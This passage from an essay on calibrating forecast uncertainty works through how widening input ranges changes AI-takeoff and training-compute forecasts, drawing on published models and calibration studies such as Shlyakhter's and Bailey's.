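| As published | 0.45 to 2.5 | 56% | 49% |
| Lognormal, same median, log spread of 1.02 | 0.14 to 8.1 | 53% | about 45% |
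| Mixture of the four distributions | 0.07 to 3.1 | 57% | about 50% |
| Without the estimate of 0.09 | 0.50 to 3.2 | 69% | about 60% |

The mixture represents all four sources most faithfully. It extends the interval mainly downwards because the sources disagree mainly at the low end. A lognormal with the same total variance extends the interval equally in both directions, and its upper end of 8.1 is far above what any of the sources suggests. An analyst who adds missing variance to an input therefore has to check the distribution's shape as well as its spread.

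The published interval for the efficiency returns is much too narrow if all four sources count. Widening it to match their spread changes the headline figure of 49% by at most 4 percentage points, while dropping one doubtful source changes it by about 11.

The capability returns have a different problem, which is that some of their input ranges are off-centre. The returns are 3.45 with the central inputs, but their median in the simulation is only 2.01. One input measures how easily AI work on some research tasks can make up for a lack of human work on others. Its central value is 0.61, but Tadepalli draws it uniformly from 0 to 0.83, a range with a midpoint of 0.42. Another input describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. Its central value is 1.31, but the middle of its range on the log scale is 0.99. A wide range makes sense for the first input because nobody has measured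 it directly, but widening it mostly downwards also made the model more pessimistic.

### When a wider input lowers the headline

All of these probabilities concern a threshold. If a lognormal quantity has median m and log spread σ, its chance of exceeding 1 is

Φ(ln m / σ)

Increasing σ moves this chance towards 50%, lowering it if the median is above the threshold and raising it if the median is below. For the efficiency returns, the chance was already near 50% because the median is so close to 1.

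In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the median is further above the threshold. In their model, improvements to AI software arrive at random times, and better software makes further improvements arrive sooner. A returns parameter, r, compares the speed-up in progress from extra research effort with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Capability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if r is above 1. They treat this infinity as a feature of the mathematics rather than a prediction.

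A lognormal distribution fitted to a 90% interval for r of 0.727 to 2.094, taken from earlier work, has a log spread of 0.32 and a median of 1.23, with a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. The table shows the results if the correct log spread is twice as large.

| Result | Log spread of 0.32 | Log spread of 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that r exceeds 1 | 74% | 63% |
| Chance that r exceeds 2 | 7% | 23% |
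| Median wait for the explosion, if r exceeds 1 | 17 months | 9 months |
| Chance of an explosion within a year | 25% | 37% |

The waits start when AI research is fully automated, and their lengths are based on the assumption that capability is then growing at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

The wider range makes an explosion less likely but makes a very early one more likely. A reader looking only at the first row might think the original range overstated the danger, while someone planning for the first year after automation would conclude that it understated the danger. The wait is proportional to 1/(r − 1), so it is extremely sensitive to r near the threshold, much as the warming estimate described earlier is to the sum of the climate's feedbacks.

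Because of that sensitivity, uncertainty about r also widens the range of waits far more than the random timing of improvements does. With r fixed at 1.39 and each improvement doubling capability, the 90% interval for the wait is about 10 to 32 months. With r uncertain and the randomness removed, it is about 5 months to 15 years, given that r exceeds 1. Li and colleagues show that the expected wait is infinite in the second case, because values of r barely above 1 produce enormous waits.

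The earlier work's central estimates imply an r of 1.39, above the interval's log-scale midpoint of 1.23. Moving the median to 1.39 while keeping the log spread at 0.32 would raise the chance of an explosion from 74% to 84%. Li and colleagues present the lognormal as an illustration, not a forecast, and they don't claim that the interval is right.

A forecast that requires two conditions can fall further. In Tadepalli's simulation, the chance that the capability returns exceed 1 is 85%, and the chance that both the capability and efficiency returns exceed 1 is 49%. Doubling the log spread of both returns lowers these chances to about 70% and about 39%, and lowers the chance that the efficiency returns exceed 1 to 53%.

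A wider range has the opposite effect when the median is on the other side of the threshold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model by the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The model calculates b, the time each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated research and improves only in research taste, or skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. Progress accelerates if b is below 1. With the model's median inputs, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but b is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

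Both percentages fit a lognormal with a median of 1.2 and a log spread of about 0.58. Doubling the log spread would raise the chance of acceleration from 38% to 44% and the chance that b is below 0.7 from 17% to 32%. As in the model of Li and colleagues, the more extreme outcome is much more sensitive to the width of the range than the headline result is.

### Inputs that share an error

The AI Futures model first forecasts when AI will automate coding, by extrapolating the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the non-profit METR. It then forecasts how fast AI will automate the rest of AI research and surpass human experts. Data support only some of the parameters, and the forecasters describe the rest as "intuitive guesses".

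The forecasters correlate the parameters that control how quickly AI improves at coding with those that control how quickly it improves at research taste, and some parameters affect both stages. In simulations where an AI that outperforms the best human coders arrives in 2027, b is below 0.7 in 35% of cases, compared with 17% overall. A forecaster who modelled the two stages separately and multiplied the probabilities would therefore underestimate the chance of early automation followed by very fast progress by about half. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, isn't sure the correlation is right. He suspects that a late start might also lead to fast progress, because much more computing power would be available by then.

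Tadepalli draws all six inputs independently, on the grounds that they come from unrelated data. But an estimate of algorithmic progress also affects the capability returns, through the share of growth in METR's task lengths that comes from software. If researchers have generally underestimated algorithmic progress, both returns are probably too low. This would make the two conditions more likely to hold together.

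If the separate chances are 56% and 85%, the chance that both conditions hold must be between 41% and 56%, however the errors are related. The simulation's headline figure of 49% is in the middle of that range. Dependence between the errors therefore matters less here than in a product of many factors.

### Correcting the output by hand

Forecasters can also adjust a model's result without changing its inputs. Eli Lifland, who also works on the AI Futures model, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo added a year to the model's dates and widened the distribution in both directions.

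Lifland's adjustment widens the distribution less than it seems to, and mostly moves it later. Measured from the end of 2025, his median wait rises from about 5 years to 6.5, and the 90th percentile rises from about 36 years to 59. On the log scale, the distance between the median and the 90th percentile grows by only about 10%. If that were the right correction, the model's understatement ratio would be about 0.9, much better than people usually achieve with their own intervals.

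His experience with the previous version of the model supports a shift of this kind. That version gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own forecast was 2030, which he now thinks was closer. With median inputs, the new model gives December 2031, five years later than the equivalent run of the old one. The forecasters attribute the difference to several changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
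|---|---|
| New estimates of parameters, mostly for the growth in task length | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading project's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before coding is automated | 2 years |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The last two rows account for three of the five years and mostly concern the model's structure. The old version implicitly assumed that improving software doesn't get harder over time. It also contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the years before a superhuman coder arrived, and it left out experiment compute.

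Wider ranges for the old model's inputs would probably have moved some probability to later dates, but they would not have removed any of these errors. Wider input ranges also do not address the choice of growth curve. Kokotajlo's version of the new model assumes that task lengths will grow faster than exponentially, and it forecasts automated coding in 2029. With exponential growth and all other values unchanged, the date is 2034.

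## Detecting and correcting an output that is too narrow

An invented model can show how an analyst might check a range and, if necessary, widen it. The model forecasts how much effective compute a company could put into its largest training run five years from now, counted in FLOP at today's algorithmic efficiency:

effective compute = budget × FLOP per dollar × utilisation × gain from algorithms

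Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical capacity that the training run actually uses. The analyst enters these figures:

| Factor | Median | 90% interval | Fold range | Share of stated variance (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 billion | $3.2 to 32 billion | 10 | 19% |
| FLOP per dollar at full utilisation | 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ | 4 | 7% |
| Utilisation | 40% | point estimate | 1 | 0% |
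| Gain from algorithms in five years | 250x | 25x to 2,500x | 100 | 75% |

If the factors are lognormal and independent, the median is 10³¹ FLOP and the 90% interval runs from 7 × 10²⁹ to 1.4 × 10³². The analyst mainly wants to know the chance of reaching 10³³ FLOP, which might be enough for some advanced system. Under this model, that chance is about 0.2%.

### The widest factor and the point estimate

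The first step is to rank the factors by their share of the variance. The gain from algorithms accounts for three-quarters of it, so the analyst should ask where its range came from, how many independent sources support it and whether it reflects their disagreements. The range amounts to 1.9x to 4.8x a year, much narrower than Epoch AI's 1x to 50x. Suppose the analyst keeps the original range for now and rejects both of Epoch AI's extremes, because 1x would mean no progress and 50x would mean a gain of more than 300 million-fold in five years.

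The analyst needs a range from outside the model to replace the point estimate for utilisation. If engineers suggest 25 to 64%, the output's log spread grows by only 1.5%. To widen the output by 10%, utilisation would need a 90% interval from 12% to 136%, which is impossible because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. The analyst can therefore adopt the engineers' range and stop working on utilisation. The output's fold range is then 225, and the chance of reaching 10³³ FLOP is just under 0.3%.

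### Estimating k from past hits

The next step is to find out how often similar intervals have been right. If h is the share of past 90% intervals that contained the true value, then

k = Φ⁻¹((1 + h)/2) / 1.645

This is the earlier coverage formula solved for k. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so 75% of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(0.75) standard deviations above the mean. The correct log spread is the stated log spread multiplied by c = 1/k.

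| Hit rate of 90% intervals | k | Widening factor c |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 3.1 |

A hit rate of 50% is a reasonable first guess for a forecaster without a record. Britton and colleagues warn that experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. The same figure appears in the title of Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are Only 50% Certain*.

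For 80% intervals, the formula uses 1.28 instead of 1.645. Boutros and colleagues found that chief financial officers' 80% intervals contained the actual return 31.5% of the time, which gives a k of 0.32. On average, the intervals implied a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points for annual stock returns, while the actual standard deviation was 17.1. The ratio of the two is also 0.32, so the formula works well here, probably because the officers' central forecasts were unbiased.

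A short record gives only a rough estimate of k. If 10 of a forecaster's 20 intervals contained the true value, the long-run hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70%, and c could be from 1.6 to 4.2. With 50 hits out of 100, c is between about 2 and 3. These ranges assume that the questions are independent. The officers' 14,800 forecasts were not independent, because they covered fewer than 20 separate years of a single stock index. In the first quarter of 2008, all 280 respondents missed.

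Epstein and colleagues correct language models' intervals without assuming a normal distribution. They take questions with known answers and measure how far each answer lies outside its interval, counting answers inside as negative distances. They then extend both ends of every new interval by the distance that would have covered 90% of the old answers. This brought coverage close to the target, but that coverage is guaranteed only if the new questions are statistically interchangeable with the old ones. For 99% intervals, the method also needs at least 99 answered questions, and few forecasters have that many. Another of their methods, which needs no answered questions, builds the interval from the probabilities that the language model gives to different answers. It raised the coverage of GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals from 63% to 85%.

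### Widening once

Suppose that the analyst's record justifies a c of 2.4. Equal understatement of independent factors carries through to the output in the same proportion, and so does an equal correction. Widening all the inputs by c therefore has exactly the same effect as widening the output by c. (It is also true of correlated factors if the correlations stay the same.)

In the example, either correction widens the output's 90% interval from 2.4 to 5.7 OOM. The interval then runs from 1.4 × 10²⁸ to 7.4 × 10³³ FLOP, with a 13% chance of reaching 10³³. Applying both corrections would multiply the original log spread by nearly 6 and widen the interval to 14 OOM. If a c of 2.4 was right, this nominal 90% interval would contain the true value 99.99% of the time.

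An analyst can easily correct for overconfidence twice, since the person who supplied the ranges may already have allowed for it. To avoid this, Gelman (2025), in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, suggests that the forecaster write down reasonable bounds without thinking hard about coverage, then widen them by a fixed factor. In an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, people's 50% intervals contained the truth only a third of the time, which implies a factor of 1.56.

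Gelman tried this on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady. His naive range of 20,000 to 100,000 became 13,000 to 150,000. The answer, 89,214, was inside the naive range, but this is little evidence on whether the widening was needed, because even badly calibrated intervals are often right. A reader of the post offered better evidence from a rating system for tournament players. Its organisers asked tournament directors to imagine the best and worst new players they might get, and divided the range between them by six to estimate a standard deviation. This worked poorly, but dividing by four, which makes the standard deviation 1.5 times as large, has worked well.

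Jon Baron, whom Gelman consulted, doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently, because he sees overconfidence as a psychological problem. Alpert and Raiffa also hesitated to simply tell people to widen their ranges, because the error varied so much between people and questions.

The two corrections have the same effect on the output, but widening the inputs makes impossible values easier to spot. With a c of 2.4, the interval for utilisation would run from 13% to 126%, and the lower end for algorithms would be 0.9x, meaning algorithms get slightly worse over five years. The analyst can reasonably leave the interval for utilisation unchanged. Widening only the intervals for the budget and the gain from algorithms still gives an output interval of 5.5 OOM, because those two factors contribute most of the variance.

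When widening a distribution, the analyst also has to choose which statistic to hold fixed. Britton and colleagues recommend the median. Holding the output's mean at its original value instead would lower the median by a factor of about 800 and make the chance of reaching 10³³ FLOP 0.24%, slightly lower than before the correction.

### When the log spread is itself uncertain

A c of 2.4 is an average for intervals whose individual errors vary. Some stated ranges are about right, while others are far too narrow. Shlyakhter allowed for this by treating t, the true spread divided by the stated one, as a random quantity:

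density of t ∝ exp(−(t − 1)² / 2u²), for t of 1 or more

The multiplier t, which scales the stated log spread, follows the right half of a normal curve that starts at 1. The larger the parameter u, the more the stated spreads tend to understate the error, and at u = 0 they are all correct. Each run of a simulation draws t and then draws the error from a normal distribution with t times the stated log spread. Shlyakhter found that a u of about 1 fitted scientific measurements and a u of about 3 fitted population and energy projections.

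In the invented model, a u of 2.4 gives the same 50% hit rate as a c of 2.4 (the two numbers are close by coincidence). Both corrections therefore fit the forecaster's record equally well, but they give different tails.

| Effective compute reaches | Stated spread | Lognormal, 2.4 times wider | Uncertain spread, u = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 1 in 390 | 13% | 15% |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 1 in 74,000 | 4.3% | 7.8% |
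| 10³⁵ FLOP | 1 in 90 million | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 1 in 750 billion | 0.2% | 2.3% |

To reach 10³⁶ FLOP with the wider lognormal, the output has to be 2.9 true spreads above the median, which is rare. If the spread is uncertain, a moderately bad stated spread can combine with a moderately large error. The likeliest combination is a true spread about 4.4 times the stated one and an error of about 1.6 true spreads. As a result, the probability falls roughly exponentially with distance, instead of with the exponential of the squared distance. For u of at least 1 and errors of at least three stated spreads, Shlyakhter gives a quick approximation:

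chance of an error larger than x stated spreads, in either direction ≈ exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

The choice of distribution also affects the 90% interval, which is 7.5 orders of magnitude wide with an uncertain spread and 5.7 with the wider lognormal. A 50% hit rate shows only how wide an interval has to be to contain half of the true values, so the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution to calculate how wide an interval would contain 90% of them.

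Scientific data suggest that the wider lognormal is the worse assumption. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) used 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities to examine how far pairs of measurements of the same quantity disagreed, relative to their combined stated uncertainty. The last column of the table shows the share of disagreements beyond five standard uncertainties predicted by a normal curve widened to match the observed share beyond two.

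| Field | Beyond 2, observed | Beyond 5, observed | Beyond 5, widened normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.08% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.04% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 1.9% |

The widened normal curve predicts too few large disagreements in every field, by a factor of 6 to 75. Even Shlyakhter's distribution may predict too few extreme errors. With a u of 1, it predicts that about 0.02% of errors exceed ten stated spreads, whereas Bailey found 0.3 to 0.9% in medicine and the two branches of physics.

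The estimate of u is uncertain too, and so is any estimate of that uncertainty. Taleb and Cirillo accept that an analyst has to stop somewhere, but they want the analyst to say openly that the stopping point is a subjective choice. With only 20 past intervals, one layer is probably as much as the data can support.

### Several values of the correlation

The input hit rate doesn't measure whether the factors' errors are correlated, so the analyst can repeat the calculation with several values of the correlation ρ and report all the results. The table uses the lognormal correction and assumes the same correlation for every pair of factors.

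| ρ | 90% interval, stated ranges | Chance of 10³³ FLOP | 90% interval, widened ranges | Chance of 10³³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.1 OOM | 0.1% | 5.2 OOM | 10% |
| 0 | 2.4 OOM | 0.3% | 5.7 OOM | 13% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 OOM | 0.9% | 6.7 OOM | 16% |
| 0.4 | 3.1 OOM | 1.8% | 7.6 OOM | 19% |

In this model, the hit rate matters more than the correlation. With four factors, one of them dominant, a ρ of 0.4 widens the output by a third, while correcting for a 50% hit rate more than doubles its width. Correlation would matter more in a model with more factors, all equally uncertain.

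The analyst should still consider the sign of the correlation between each pair of inputs. The budget and the gain from algorithms both depend on investment in AI, so their errors are probably positively correlated. If heavy demand also makes chips more expensive, the errors in the budget and FLOP per dollar will be negatively correlated. If several experts supplied the ranges, joint sampling can replace some of this guesswork.

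If the hit rate comes from past outputs of the whole model instead of its inputs, it already includes the effect of any correlation between the factors. Adding the correlation again would be another double correction.

### A direct judgement of the output

As a last check, the analyst can write down a 90% interval for effective compute before looking at the simulation's output, preferably based on different evidence, such as past growth in the total. Cotra went further and started from a target of ±5 OOM for her compute requirement.

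Suppose the direct judgement spans 3.1 OOM, compared with 2.4 for the product of the stated ranges. A ρ of 0.4 would explain the difference, and so would stated ranges that are three-quarters as wide as they should be. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, only that the analyst's beliefs about the parts and the whole are inconsistent. If the direct interval were wider than 4 OOM, no correlation could reconcile it with the stated ranges, because their product spans only 4 OOM even with perfectly correlated errors. The analyst would then have to widen an input or look for a missing factor.

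The direct interval is probably too narrow as well, because it is a judgement by the same kind of forecaster, so its agreement with the model's interval is weak evidence that either is right. It may help to ask someone else how likely the true value is to fall within the model's interval. Baron's list of remedies for overconfidence includes a study of this approach, in which people evaluate an interval instead of producing one.

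### Errors that widening does not fix

A widening factor from one set of forecasts may be wrong for another, even if the same kind of person makes both. From 2001 to 2011, 36.8% of outcomes fell within the financial officers' 80% intervals. Correcting the officers' later forecasts based on that record would have meant widening the intervals by a factor of 2.7. But only 24% of the later outcomes fell within the original intervals, so the widened ones would have contained about 59% of outcomes instead of 80%.

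The value of k also depends on the time horizon. Economists' ranges for less than a year ahead tend to be too wide, so widening them would make them worse. For one to two years ahead, *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, estimates that squared errors are two to four times the stated variances, which implies a k of 0.7 to 0.5. These estimates are imprecise, and for inflation the economists may have been calibrated at every horizon. But if k can change this much within two years, nobody should be confident about its value for a forecast of AI in 2040.

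Shlyakhter acknowledged that analysts usually have only partly relevant data and must choose the closest match. He recommended stating the widening factor clearly and applying it after the standard analysis, so that others can reverse it. Being able to reverse the widening is a good reason to widen the output instead of the inputs when the same k applies to every input.

Widening an interval symmetrically also doesn't correct a wrong centre. Suppose the true median in the example is 10³³ FLOP and the original log spread was right. The original 90% interval then contains the true value only 12% of the time, and widening it by a factor of 2.4 raises its coverage to 89%. But the widened forecast still gives values above 10³³ FLOP a 13% chance, when the real chance is 50%, and gives values below 10³¹ a 50% chance, when they are very unlikely. If past errors mostly went in one direction, the analyst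 should move the median. Another of Gelman's readers did this for project costs. He added up the parts he could identify and then raised the total, and his projects almost always came in on or under budget.

Errors in the model's structure do not appear in any input range. For example, suppose the electricity supply limits the training run to 10²⁸ FLOP of physical compute, whatever the budget. With the stated ranges, the limit applies in about 95% of simulation runs, and the median falls from 10³¹ to about 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute. An analyst who thinks of this possibility can build a second version of the model and mix the two, but the input ranges don't reveal it. Bailey describes an error that went unnoticed at the Large Electron Positron collider, where for the first five years nobody realised that passing trains were affecting measurements of a particle's mass. Current was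 leaking from the railway lines and flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe.

### Whether the corrected forecast is still useful

The top of a 90% interval spanning 5.7 OOM is more than 500,000 times the bottom. Barnett similarly concluded that we could learn little from Cotra's model about when advanced AI might arrive if its input ranges were honest. For anyone who wants a single number or a narrow range, the objection is correct that such a wide forecast is of little use, however it is presented.

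People usually defend a wide forecast by saying that it still shows which factor to study. In the example, halving the corrected log spread of the gain from algorithms would narrow the output from 5.7 to 3.9 OOM, while halving the other three together would narrow it only to 5.1. But the analyst already knew that algorithms mattered most before making any correction, because widening every input by the same factor leaves each one's share of the variance unchanged. The defense is stronger when the factors have separate records, because the correction can then change which research looks worthwhile. For example, if the hit rate was 80% for ranges like the one for algorithms and 50% for ranges like the one for the budget, and the other two ranges were correct, the budget's share of the variance would rise from 18% to 46%, almost level with the 50% for algorithms.

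Even a uniform correction changes the probabilities that decisions depend on. The stated ranges give a 0.3% chance of reaching 10³³ FLOP, which a planner might reasonably ignore. Estimating the widening factor from 20 past intervals narrows it only to between 1.6 and 4.2, so the corrected chance could be anywhere from 4% to 25%. Even the lowest figure is about 15 times the original estimate.
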